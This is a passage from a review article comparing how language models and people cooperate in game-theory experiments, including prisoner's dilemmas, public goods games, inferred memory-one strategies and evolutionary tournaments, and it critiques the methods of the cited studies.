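| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8; 3 Pro: 56.2; 3.1 Pro: 35.7; 2.5 Flash: 28.5; 2.5 Flash with thinking: 26.5; 2.0 Flash: 8.3 |
| Others | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4; Ministral 14B: 37.5; DeepSeek R1: 36.6; DeepSeek V3: 31.0; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 |

Each rate averages ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and one game each about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar. The models were far more alike in games of pure competition, such as auctions, and in games where players only have to choose the same option.

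Affonso reports opposite trends at two companies. Over successive generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 per cent to 1.5, while that of Google's models rose from 8.3 to 56.8. The OpenAI figures compare a Mini model with a smaller Nano model, but the rate also fell among the Mini models alone, from 50.3 per cent to 38.5 and then 6.3. The rate for OpenAI's larger models fell from 53.7 per cent (GPT-4.1) to 23.0 (GPT-5.3), then rose to 48.4 (GPT-5.4). Google's rise holds for its Flash models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less often than Gemini 3 Pro. These results are therefore stronger evidence of abrupt change between versions than of a steady trend at either company.

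The models also did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five games per pairing. The other nine, including the four most cooperative Claude models and GPT-5.4, played only the programmed strategies, with one game per pairing.

Most of the models cooperated far more after the other player had cooperated, so their cooperation rates depended partly on their opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after cooperation and 5.1 per cent after defection. Its opponents had cooperated in half of the preceding rounds, while those of Opus 4.6 had cooperated in 72 per cent. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, its cooperation rate after the opening round would have been about 51 per cent instead of 37, which closes almost half the gap between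 the two models. Opus's opponents cooperated more partly because Opus itself did, since tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move.

### The last round

The models were told that most of these games lasted ten rounds. Defecting in round ten requires only the first step of backward induction. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for the models whose round-by-round results Affonso publishes.

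| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

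Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of their games at the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games until round nine and then always defected. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected almost all the time.

Gemini 3 Pro's play resembled the threshold strategies that Embrey and colleagues' students learned, except that it waited until the final round to switch to defection. Its written reasoning also changed in that round, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to words such as "defect". This is sensible self-interest, because a player who looks cooperative gets cooperation from others for nine rounds and loses nothing by defecting in the tenth.

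The Claude models are harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that they cooperate for the sake of cooperating, noting that fairness and mutual benefit appear in their reasoning even in the last round, but grants that they may simply not apply backward induction. The second explanation fits the results well. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about as often in round ten as in round nine, as one would expect from a player that copies its opponent's last move and ignores that the game is about to end. Such a player's final cooperation rate depends mostly on how many of its opponents are still cooperating.

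### The human figure of 37 per cent

Affonso places the human cooperation rate, 37 per cent, near the middle of the models' range. However, the human rate comes from single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, while the models' rates come from repeated play in ten games. People often cooperate far more at the start of a repeated game. In Embrey and colleagues' eight-round version with the milder temptation to defect, first-round cooperation was between 80 and 88 per cent, though it was 45 per cent among Mei and colleagues' classroom players.

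The human baselines are so far apart that whether a model cooperates more often than people can depend on which group it is compared with. GPT-4.1 opened with cooperation in 90 per cent of its games, twice the rate of the classroom players but about the same as the experienced students. GPT-5 Nano did so in 2 per cent of its games, less often than either group. The Claude models always opened with cooperation, more often than both groups.

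Affonso compares the models' cooperation in the last round with results from repeated games between people, where 10 to 20 per cent cooperate in that round. Three of the Claude models cooperated far more often, at 56 to 59 per cent, and Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 per cent of the time. But people in those experiments played other people, many of whom had already stopped cooperating, while some of the Claude models' opponents were programs that never defect. The gap would probably shrink if people and models faced the same opponents.

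### The same 121 games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) avoided the mismatch between single and repeated rounds by replicating one human experiment. In that experiment, held in 2014, more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games on tablets against random opponents. The replication used three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and no new human players.

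Mutual cooperation always earned 10 points and mutual defection 5. A lone cooperator received between 0 and 10 points and a lone defector between 5 and 15, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 games. These include prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, games of chicken, and games like the prisoner's delight. Each model played every game 20 times.

The researchers measured the fit with the mean squared difference and the correlation, *r*. The mean squared difference is the average, across games, of the squared gap between two cooperation rates, so zero is a perfect match. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of rates rise and fall together perfectly, even if one is always higher.

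| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from people | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
| *r* with people | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Difference from Nash equilibrium | 0.089 | 0.182 | 0.036 | – |
| *r* with Nash equilibrium | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.93 | – |

Llama's play was closest to people's, while Qwen's followed the equilibrium. The square root of the first measure gives a typical gap per game of about 18 percentage points between Llama and people, and 31 between the equilibrium and people. Llama therefore predicts these players' behavior better than the equilibrium does, but still only roughly.

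People cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Qwen and Mistral cooperated more often, at 57 and 72 per cent, while Llama, the most human-like of the three models, cooperated less often, at 40 per cent. The equilibrium cooperation rate averaged 50 per cent, close to the human average, but the human and equilibrium rates differ widely in individual games. People cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, where the equilibrium rate is zero, and sometimes defect where cooperation is the better choice.

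The original experimenters had explained the human pattern by sorting players into five types. Optimists (20 per cent) cooperate if mutual cooperation pays more than exploiting the other player. Pessimists (21 per cent) cooperate if being exploited pays more than mutual defection. Envious players (30 per cent) cooperate only if a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector. Trustful players (17 per cent) always cooperate, and the remaining 12 per cent choose roughly at random. If everyone followed these rules exactly, only the trustful players and half of the random ones, 23 per cent in all, would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Mistral's choices resembled those of the optimists.

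Llama matched human play only after the researchers had worked considerably on the setup. When they asked for a choice without any reasoning, its answers looked almost random. They rewrote the instructions over several rounds of testing, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and used Qwen to discard answers that contained errors or contradictions. They did not filter the human answers this way. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also used Llama to predict play in 320 further games and published their plan for a human experiment in advance. That experiment will be a stronger test.

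Qwen's result also depends on the set-up. The same model always cooperated in Gao and Raffo's experiment, where they prompted it to act as a human being.

### Reasoning before the choice

Reasoning may be one cause of low cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first varied how much GPT-4o reasoned in a one-shot public goods game. Each of four players could keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot that doubled. When GPT-4o chose immediately, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. That rate fell by about 60 per cent when it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, and was 33 per cent with fifteen steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again reduced cooperation by 58 per cent.

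Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, again without human players. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
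| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even with reasoning. In the other two pairs, the reasoning model cooperated far less, but o1 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. The experiment on GPT-4o alone is better evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation. The Claude pair, which is the same model with reasoning switched on or off, shows that reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

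Li and Shirado's "Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models" takes its title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, which found that people who decided quickly contributed more in a public goods game. The 2012 study's explanation, which other researchers dispute, is that people are generous by intuition and selfish on reflection. For models, Li and Shirado suggest, but have not tested, that training on human feedback encourages generosity, while reasoning methods descend partly from programs built to win at poker, a zero-sum game.

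A plainer explanation is that a model working through the payoffs of a single round will find that defection dominates. It still needs a reason to consider only its own points, and the prompt gave none. In one trial, GPT-4o added that reason itself, ending its list of steps with the need to protect its self-interest.

If so, reasoning should reduce cooperation less in repeated games, where a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate. Affonso's results fit this prediction. Turning on thinking changed the cooperation rate by half a point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek R1 cooperated more often than DeepSeek V3. The models and prompts also differed from Li and Shirado's, so repetition may not fully explain the difference in results.

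Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round game with groups of four made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both. The players did not know how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. In evenly mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on and o1 cooperated more, and the overall cooperation rate ended below 50 per cent. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and still received a share of the pot. But all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

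### Post-training and a longer history

Affonso suspected that post-training explains the differences between companies' models, but could compare only finished models. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of small open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and OLMo, at three stages of training: after learning to predict text, after further training on example answers, and after training on preferences or rewards.

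Each of these 21 versions played copies of itself for 200 rounds in seven games, without human players. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99 per cent and the goal as maximising points over the long run, so even a selfish player had reason to cooperate. The prompt also showed the model either the last two rounds or the last 40.

The prisoner's dilemma in this study had three players, each of whom could give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent across four payoff settings when the prompt showed 40 rounds. The last column shows the average change over six games, in percentage points, when the prompt showed 40 rounds instead of two.

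| Stage of training | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Effect of longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 53 to 54 | 57 to 60 | −1.2 |
| After example answers | 13 to 16 | 34 to 43 | −8.1 |
| After preferences or rewards | 9 to 12 | 31 to 42 | −10.9 |

Models cooperated less after post-training, and most of the drop had already appeared after training on example answers. In six of the seven model families, a longer history also reduced cooperation more at both later training stages than at the first. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that defects in response to a defection gives its partner a reason to do the same, and that cooperation keeps declining if neither readily returns to it.

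The high cooperation rates at the first stage may partly reflect random choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, they stayed near 54 per cent even when the benefit of cooperating fell by more than half relative to its cost. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the payoffs may have had little effect on these models' choices. However, the models joined about 87 per cent of the time in a game where a group project succeeds only if enough players join, so they were not choosing at random in every game.

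The apparent effect of the last stage of training depended on whether the game was repeated. In a single round of the public goods game, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than models trained only on example answers. This fits Li and Shirado's suggestion that training on human feedback encourages generosity. But in repeated play, where the models had to respond to one another, those trained on preferences or rewards contributed slightly less often.

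Liu and colleagues also gave all 21 versions identical records of past play, and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. On average, this made little difference to cooperation in the public goods game (74 per cent in a final round, 73 otherwise) or the prisoner's dilemma (61 and 64). It made more difference in a shared-resource game, where restraint rose from 44 per cent in a final round to 59 per cent otherwise. Small open models, at least, often cooperate whether or not anyone can reward or punish them later.

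Past play still influenced models in a final round, when a purely self-interested player would keep its points whatever the records showed. In a separate test of the public goods game, showing models the records lowered their contributions by an average of 16 points after training on example answers and 12 after training on preferences or rewards, although the results differed widely between model families.

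The study partly supports Affonso's suspicion, because cooperation changed within a model family as post-training proceeded. But post-training did not always make models less cooperative. In one family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a later round of training to follow instructions raised cooperation again. The largest models in the study have about 8 billion parameters, and the leading companies' models may respond differently.

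### Retrieving the answer

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looks for a cause in how people and models arrive at a choice. The argument starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people cannot carry out all the calculation that classical theory assumes and rely on shortcuts instead. Behavioural economists often describe a human choice as the classical solution plus a correction, which Teo writes as δ:

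- human choice = classical solution + δ
- model's choice = classical solution

In the ultimatum game, the classical solution is for the responder to accept any offer above zero. But people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total, and economists account for this by adding a term for fairness to the responder's utility function.

Teo argues that a model retrieves the solutions to standard games from its training text, so it isn't affected by the limits of memory, attention and emotion that produce δ in people. In a game that no text describes, a model would have to calculate, and its errors would reflect its own limits. Teo accepts that reasoning models do calculate, but argues that their limits are computing budget and prompt length, whereas people seldom think more than one or two steps ahead about what others will do.

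Qwen stayed close to the equilibrium across 121 games, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected in single rounds. In Cobben and colleagues' study, models given only the payoffs reached mutual defection in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas.

But the argument doesn't easily explain why some models cooperate so often. Retrieving the classical solution, which is to defect, should be especially easy in a game as widely discussed as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yet GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, cooperated in 96 of 100 trials.

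Teo's survey of fifteen earlier studies includes the GPT-3.5 result. Teo describes models as "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging than humans", which combines opposite findings, because a player who cooperates more in this game moves away from the Nash equilibrium. The survey also includes an exception to the cooperative trend, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello's finding that Llama 3 cooperated less than people.

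One reply is that the classical solution need not be the Nash equilibrium. Teo allows other benchmarks, including quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but choose the option with the higher payoff more often. Even under that benchmark, players cooperate less than 50 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Another reply is that cooperative models retrieve something else, such as the many texts that praise tit-for-tat or mutual trust. If so, models still choose by retrieval, but their choice can no longer be equated with the classical solution.

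Teo proposes four tests for telling a human-like correction from noise. The correction should vary with features of the situation, go in the direction predicted by a known bias such as loss aversion, depend on earlier choices in repeated play, and persist when the wording changes. A model that passed all four tests without being prompted to would refute the argument. The evidence so far is mixed. Models' choices vary with the situation, and Liu and colleagues found that past play affects them even in a final round. But many results change with the wording of the prompt, which Teo would expect from retrieval. None of these studies applied all four tests to the same set of answers.

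To predict people's choices by adding the equation's human correction to a model's choice, researchers would have to measure the correction separately for each model. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it would have to raise DeepSeek-R1's cooperation rate from zero but lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from nearly 100 per cent.

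## How models respond to defection

Two players can have the same cooperation rate and still give an opponent very different incentives. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, a player who chooses at random and a player using tit-for-tat will both cooperate in about half the rounds. If the opponent starts to defect in every round, the random player still cooperates half the time, so the opponent averages 3 points a round, as much as mutual cooperation would give. Against tit-for-tat, the same opponent gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round. To judge how a player will fare against an adversary, researchers need to know whether it retaliates, whether it forgives, and whether an opponent can gain by exploiting it.

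### Five probabilities

A memory-one strategy is a rule for choosing a move based only on the previous round. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so five numbers define the strategy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each outcome. In the best-known strategies, every probability is 1 or 0. The last column shows what an opponent who always defects earns in each round under the standard payoffs.

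| Strategy | Opening round | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the player defected | After both defected | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5, 1, 5, 1, … |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5, 1, 5, 1, … |

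All four strategies start by cooperating, keep cooperating with a cooperator and retaliate against a defector. They differ only in what they do after defecting themselves. Grim trigger needs only one round of memory to keep defecting, because once it has defected, the previous round is never again one in which both players cooperated. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting against a player who doesn't retaliate, but tries cooperating again after both defect. Forgiver defects once and then returns to cooperation, whatever the other player did.

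The strategies also differ in how they handle accidental defections. Suppose two players use the same strategy and one defects once by mistake. Two grim trigger players then defect for the rest of the game. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, which earns each an average of 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. Two Forgivers do the same, because each returns to cooperation just as the other retaliates.

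### A constant defector against Forgiver

Forgiver cooperates in the first round, so a constant defector gets 5 points. Forgiver retaliates in the second round, and the defector gets 1. Both have now defected, so Forgiver cooperates again and the cycle repeats. The defector averages 3 points a round, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation, while Forgiver averages half a point.

In an endless game, then, the opponent does equally well by always defecting or always cooperating. If the game may end, defecting is slightly better, because the 5 always comes before the 1. With a chance *p* of another round, a constant defector expects (5 + *p*)/(1 − *p*²) points and a cooperator 3/(1 − *p*), a difference of 2/(1 + *p*), which is always between 1 and 2 points. When *p* is 99 per cent, the defector expects 301 points instead of 300, while Forgiver's total falls from 300 to about 50. Against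 grim trigger, the same defector would expect only 104.

Grim trigger is therefore much better at discouraging deliberate defection, while win-stay, lose-shift recovers better from an accident.

### The strategies of five models

Pal and colleagues inferred a memory-one strategy from each model's answers about every possible previous round, then calculated how that strategy would do against opponents the model had never met. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated when the prompt set no goal. The last row, worked out from these counts, gives the average points per round that a constant defector would earn against each strategy in a very long game.

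| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After only the other defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| After only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| After both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |
| Constant defector's average | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

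The five models would look almost identical with a cooperative partner, but a constant defector would do three times as well against Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 as against GPT-4o.

Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies are Nash equilibria in an endless game, meaning that no opponent can earn more against a strategy than a copy of that strategy would. In a game expected to last 100 rounds, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B remain equilibria. Claude Sonnet 4 plays Forgiver exactly and GPT-5 nearly does, so a constant defector gains about a point against either.

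These strategies come from prompts that show one past round, and a longer history can change them. When Pal and colleagues showed the models two past rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 became harder to exploit because it retaliated for two rounds instead of one after being exploited. A player who always defects would then earn 5, 1, 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.3 per round, and would do better by cooperating. Llama 3.3 70B became easier to exploit. It almost always cooperated unless the other player had exploited it twice in a row, so a player who always defects would soon settle into a cycle of 5, 5, 1, an average of 3.7.

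### A shorter game or a larger temptation

Pal and colleagues next replaced the words "several rounds" with a stated 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance that the game would end after each round. In theory, players should cooperate less and forgive less as the game becomes more likely to end.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the prediction. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5 returned to cooperation 43 times out of 50 when the chance of ending was 1 per cent, but only 9 times when it was 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with cooperation 49 times at 1 per cent and much less often at 50 per cent, where the paper gives the count as 10 in one table and 23 in another. The other four models still opened with cooperation at least 49 times out of 50, even when the game would last only two rounds on average. Experienced human players open with cooperation much less often when another round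 is unlikely.

Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver whatever the chance that the game would end after each round. In the shortest game, a player who always defects against Forgiver scores 7.3 points on average, while one who cooperates scores 6. Llama 3.3 70B played grim trigger or something very close to it in all four versions. It had been fairly forgiving when the prompt mentioned "several rounds", but it was no longer forgiving even with a 1 per cent chance of ending, which allows 100 rounds on average. The new wording probably mattered more to Llama's play than the length of the game.

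Pal and colleagues varied the temptation to defect by setting *x*, the number of points a player gained by defecting instead of cooperating, to every whole number from 0 to 10. This gain was the same whatever the other player did. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points and a lone cooperator got nothing, so when *x* was 10, mutual defection earned as much as mutual cooperation.

Most of the models became less cooperative as *x* rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with cooperation 50 times out of 50 when *x* was 3, but only 5 times when *x* was 9. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation almost every time until *x* reached 10, but became slower to return to cooperation after defecting. GPT-4o moved from a win-stay, lose-shift strategy to grim trigger. Llama 3.3 70B responded erratically, forgiving an exploitation 13 times when *x* was 2, 30 times when *x* was 3, and 5 times when *x* was 5.

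Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver for every value of *x* below 10. An opponent can exploit this policy when *x* is 9, because constant defection then earns 19 and 9 points alternately. That averages 14 points, compared with 10 for cooperating.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Pal and colleagues also had the models play actual games, with the full history in the prompt. Each model played once against each of the others and once against a copy of itself, which makes 15 games. When the models were told that a game would last "at least 10 rounds", they all cooperated in every round. When they were told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of each game and then defected, while the other four models never defected. In each game against another model, GPT-5 earned 32 points and its opponent earned 27. Against its copy, it earned 28, less than the 30 that each player earned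 in games without GPT-5.

The other models cooperated in the last round, although defecting would have earned them more points and could not be punished later. Pal and colleagues did not test why only GPT-5 defected. In a separate experiment, the prompt described a single round and ruled out any further interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected all 50 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro defected 42 times, and Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated. Three of the four models that cooperated in round ten usually defect when a round stands alone, so a general reluctance to defect doesn't explain their cooperation. They apparently treated the last round of a longer game differently.

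Reasoning may have helped GPT-5, which Pal and colleagues ran at a high reasoning setting. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and cooperated to the end. GPT-5 took only the first step of backward induction, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's ten-round games.

Such results also vary widely with the prompt. GPT-4o never cooperated in the single-round experiment, but it cooperated in 95 of 100 trials when Li and Shirado gave it a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

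### Opponents of varying hostility

Pal and colleagues calculated the results of 15 tournaments among the five inferred strategies, and Claude Sonnet 4's strategy came first in 12. The tournaments covered the original prompt, the different chances of the game ending, the different payoffs and the instruction to "play like a pro". But hardly any of the strategies defected persistently, so Forgiver rarely faced opponents that exploit it.

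Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested older models against opponents that could be far more hostile. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played games of 100 rounds, with no human players. The opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 1 across games, and the researchers repeated every game 100 times.

Llama 3 cooperated in nearly 100 per cent of rounds when the opponent always cooperated, but in fewer than 30 per cent otherwise. Llama 2 almost always defected against opponents who cooperated less than 40 per cent of the time, and its cooperation rose steeply once the opponent's rate passed 60 or 70 per cent. GPT-3.5 was the least responsive. It cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds even against opponents who mostly defected, and did not always cooperate with an opponent who never defected.

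Grim trigger would produce nearly the same pattern as Llama 3's seemingly ruthless results. An opponent who cooperates 90 per cent of the time first defects in round ten, on average, and grim trigger then defects in the remaining 90 rounds. A statistical comparison with known strategies also found that grim trigger fitted Llama 3 best. Because these opponents chose at random, punishment could not change their behaviour, and constant defection would have earned the most points against all of them. The experiment therefore measures how models react to hostility, but not whether their retaliation would stop an opponent from defecting.

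Llama 2's response to defection also depended on how much history the prompt contained. Against an opponent that always defected, it switched to defection within about ten rounds. With the whole history in the prompt, it then drifted back towards cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50, so an adversary could have exploited it by playing long enough. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting, so Fontana and colleagues used that setting for the main experiment.

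Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, while Llama 3 was closer to them. Their evidence about people comes from older experiments, in which most players defected almost every time when the game was likely to be short and the temptation to defect was large. When conditions favoured cooperation, more of them used tit-for-tat or grim trigger. But people faced harsh conditions because of the payoffs and the length of the game, whereas the models faced harsh opponents. The comparison therefore gives a rough idea of people's usual strategies but does not show what people would have done against the same random players.

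In another test of older models, Han and colleagues gave a model four neighbours who all cooperated for five rounds and then replaced them with defectors in stages. GPT-4 cooperated at a high rate at first, but almost never did so after three of the four neighbours had defected. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time even when all its neighbours cooperated. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the other two models, Claude and Mixtral.

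### Evolutionary tournaments

An evolutionary tournament tests whether a way of responding to defection survives among many others. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven of them for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using small or older models and no human players. Most began with 24 players, with two copies each of two models and ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every player met every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result, and adjusted the counts to total 24 again. After five phases, successful strategies had spread and weak ones had disappeared.

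The models were prompted to maximise their score and were told the probability that the game would end after each round. The table shows cooperation rates (%) for the two models in the main comparison.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 85 | 88 |
| 25 per cent | 77 | 87 |
| 75 per cent | 2 | 96 |

When the chance was 10 per cent, GPT-4o mini went from two copies to three and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. At 25 per cent, no strategy gained or lost a copy. At 75 per cent, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with 16 of the 24 places. The other eight went to suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then repeats the other player's previous move.

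A game with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so the opening move largely decides the result. GPT-4o mini died out, as did tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the other strategies that open with cooperation. In one written explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75 per cent chance but still chose to cooperate, to build trust for later rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its play much more than GPT-4o mini did when games were shorter, as game theory recommends.

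In the last tournament, three models faced one another, a random player and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy and chooses the best reply. The tournament began with four copies of each player, and the chance of ending was 10 per cent. The first five rows give cooperation rates as percentages.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 96 | 96 | 93 |
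| After both cooperated | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| After only the other defected | 63 | 47 | 9 |
| After only the model defected | 65 | 32 | 16 |
| After both defected | 40 | 16 | 15 |
| Final number of copies | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The overall rates differ by 3 points, but the rates after an exploitation differ by 54. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute GPT-4o mini's decline to its forgiving play, which let tougher players exploit it. But Claude 3 Haiku forgave even more often and gained a copy, so forgiveness alone can't explain the decline.

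These rates are not true memory-one strategies, because the models saw up to 20 past rounds. Each model also met a different mix of situations. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main tournaments only once, so a gain or loss of one copy could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's collapse to 2 per cent cooperation is much stronger evidence because the change was so large. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne describes putting newer models in charge of fictional nuclear powers, where a mistaken retaliation would do far more harm than losing a few points.

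### An opponent who changes strategy

Unlike these studies, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports an experiment in which people and a model faced the same defectors. Ten people each played an opponent with a fixed strategy, an opponent who switched strategy partway through, and a model identified only as the paper's best performer. That model also played the first two kinds of opponent. The main measure was how many rounds a player needed to recover after the switch.

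Singh and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well models adapt. In the abstract, they report that models match or surpass people's ability to adapt. The results table supports this, since the model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. But in the introduction they conclude that models adapt more slowly than people. They also write that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but the table gives 62 per cent for people and 67 per cent for the model.

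The reported payoffs don't fit the cooperation rates either. A player earns at most 3 points in a round when cooperating and at most 5 when defecting. At a cooperation rate of 81.4 per cent, the highest possible average is about 3.4 points per round, but the table lists an average of 4.25 for the model against the fixed opponent. Both figures can be right only if they cover different rounds. The checklist attached to the paper also states that the study used no human subjects. Singh and colleagues asked a useful question, but their paper cannot settle whether people or models adapt faster.

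### Fixed and changing partners

Better human evidence comes from comparing games with fixed partners to games where partners change every round. Fixed partners both know that a player can punish the other for defecting, whereas a player who retaliates after partners change punishes someone else. People generally cooperate more with fixed partners, which is consistent with the prospect of retaliation, or of a reward for cooperating, influencing them.

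In a 2014 experiment, players arranged in a ring gave up 10 points per neighbour when they cooperated, and each neighbour received two, four or six times that amount. People sustained cooperation when this multiple was larger than their number of neighbours. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling the models to pretend to be human and running each condition five times.

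GPT-4 took the payoffs into account, even though it reversed the human pattern with two neighbours and a multiple of six. In the fixed ring, it tended to cooperate when the multiple was at least the number of neighbours, which is close to the human rule. GPT-3.5 cooperated around 50 per cent of the time whatever the payoffs, and often alternated between more and less cooperation from one round to the next, which the human players did not do.

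Gao and Raffo's 2026 tests of five small models give only limited support for the idea that models generally reverse the human tendency to cooperate less when partners change. Only Phi Mini MoE and Llama 3.1 8B clearly cooperated more when partners changed. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell slightly, as people's does, from 93 to 88 per cent. Each model played each condition only once, for 100 rounds.

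Llama 4 also gave mixed results in the larger network study by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues. The evidence shows that several models fail to reproduce a large and well-established human response, even when the prompt specifies whether they will meet the same partner again. It does not show that models in general move in the opposite direction from people.

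## Bargaining, and games that people play with models

The rules of the prisoner's dilemma fix the reward for mutual cooperation, but in bargaining the players have to settle the terms themselves. Suppose a seller will accept as little as $100 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $200. Both gain at any price in between, but a higher price gives more of the gain to the seller and less to the buyer. Either can hold out for a better price, at the risk of losing the deal.

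The ultimatum game is the shortest kind of bargaining, with one offer and one reply. People offer 40 per cent of the sum on average. In longer bargaining, players can learn from refusals. They also often keep their limits secret, since a seller who would accept $100 has no reason to admit it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are secret, no voluntary way of trading can in general make honesty each side's best strategy and also secure every deal that would benefit both.

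### Trading chips

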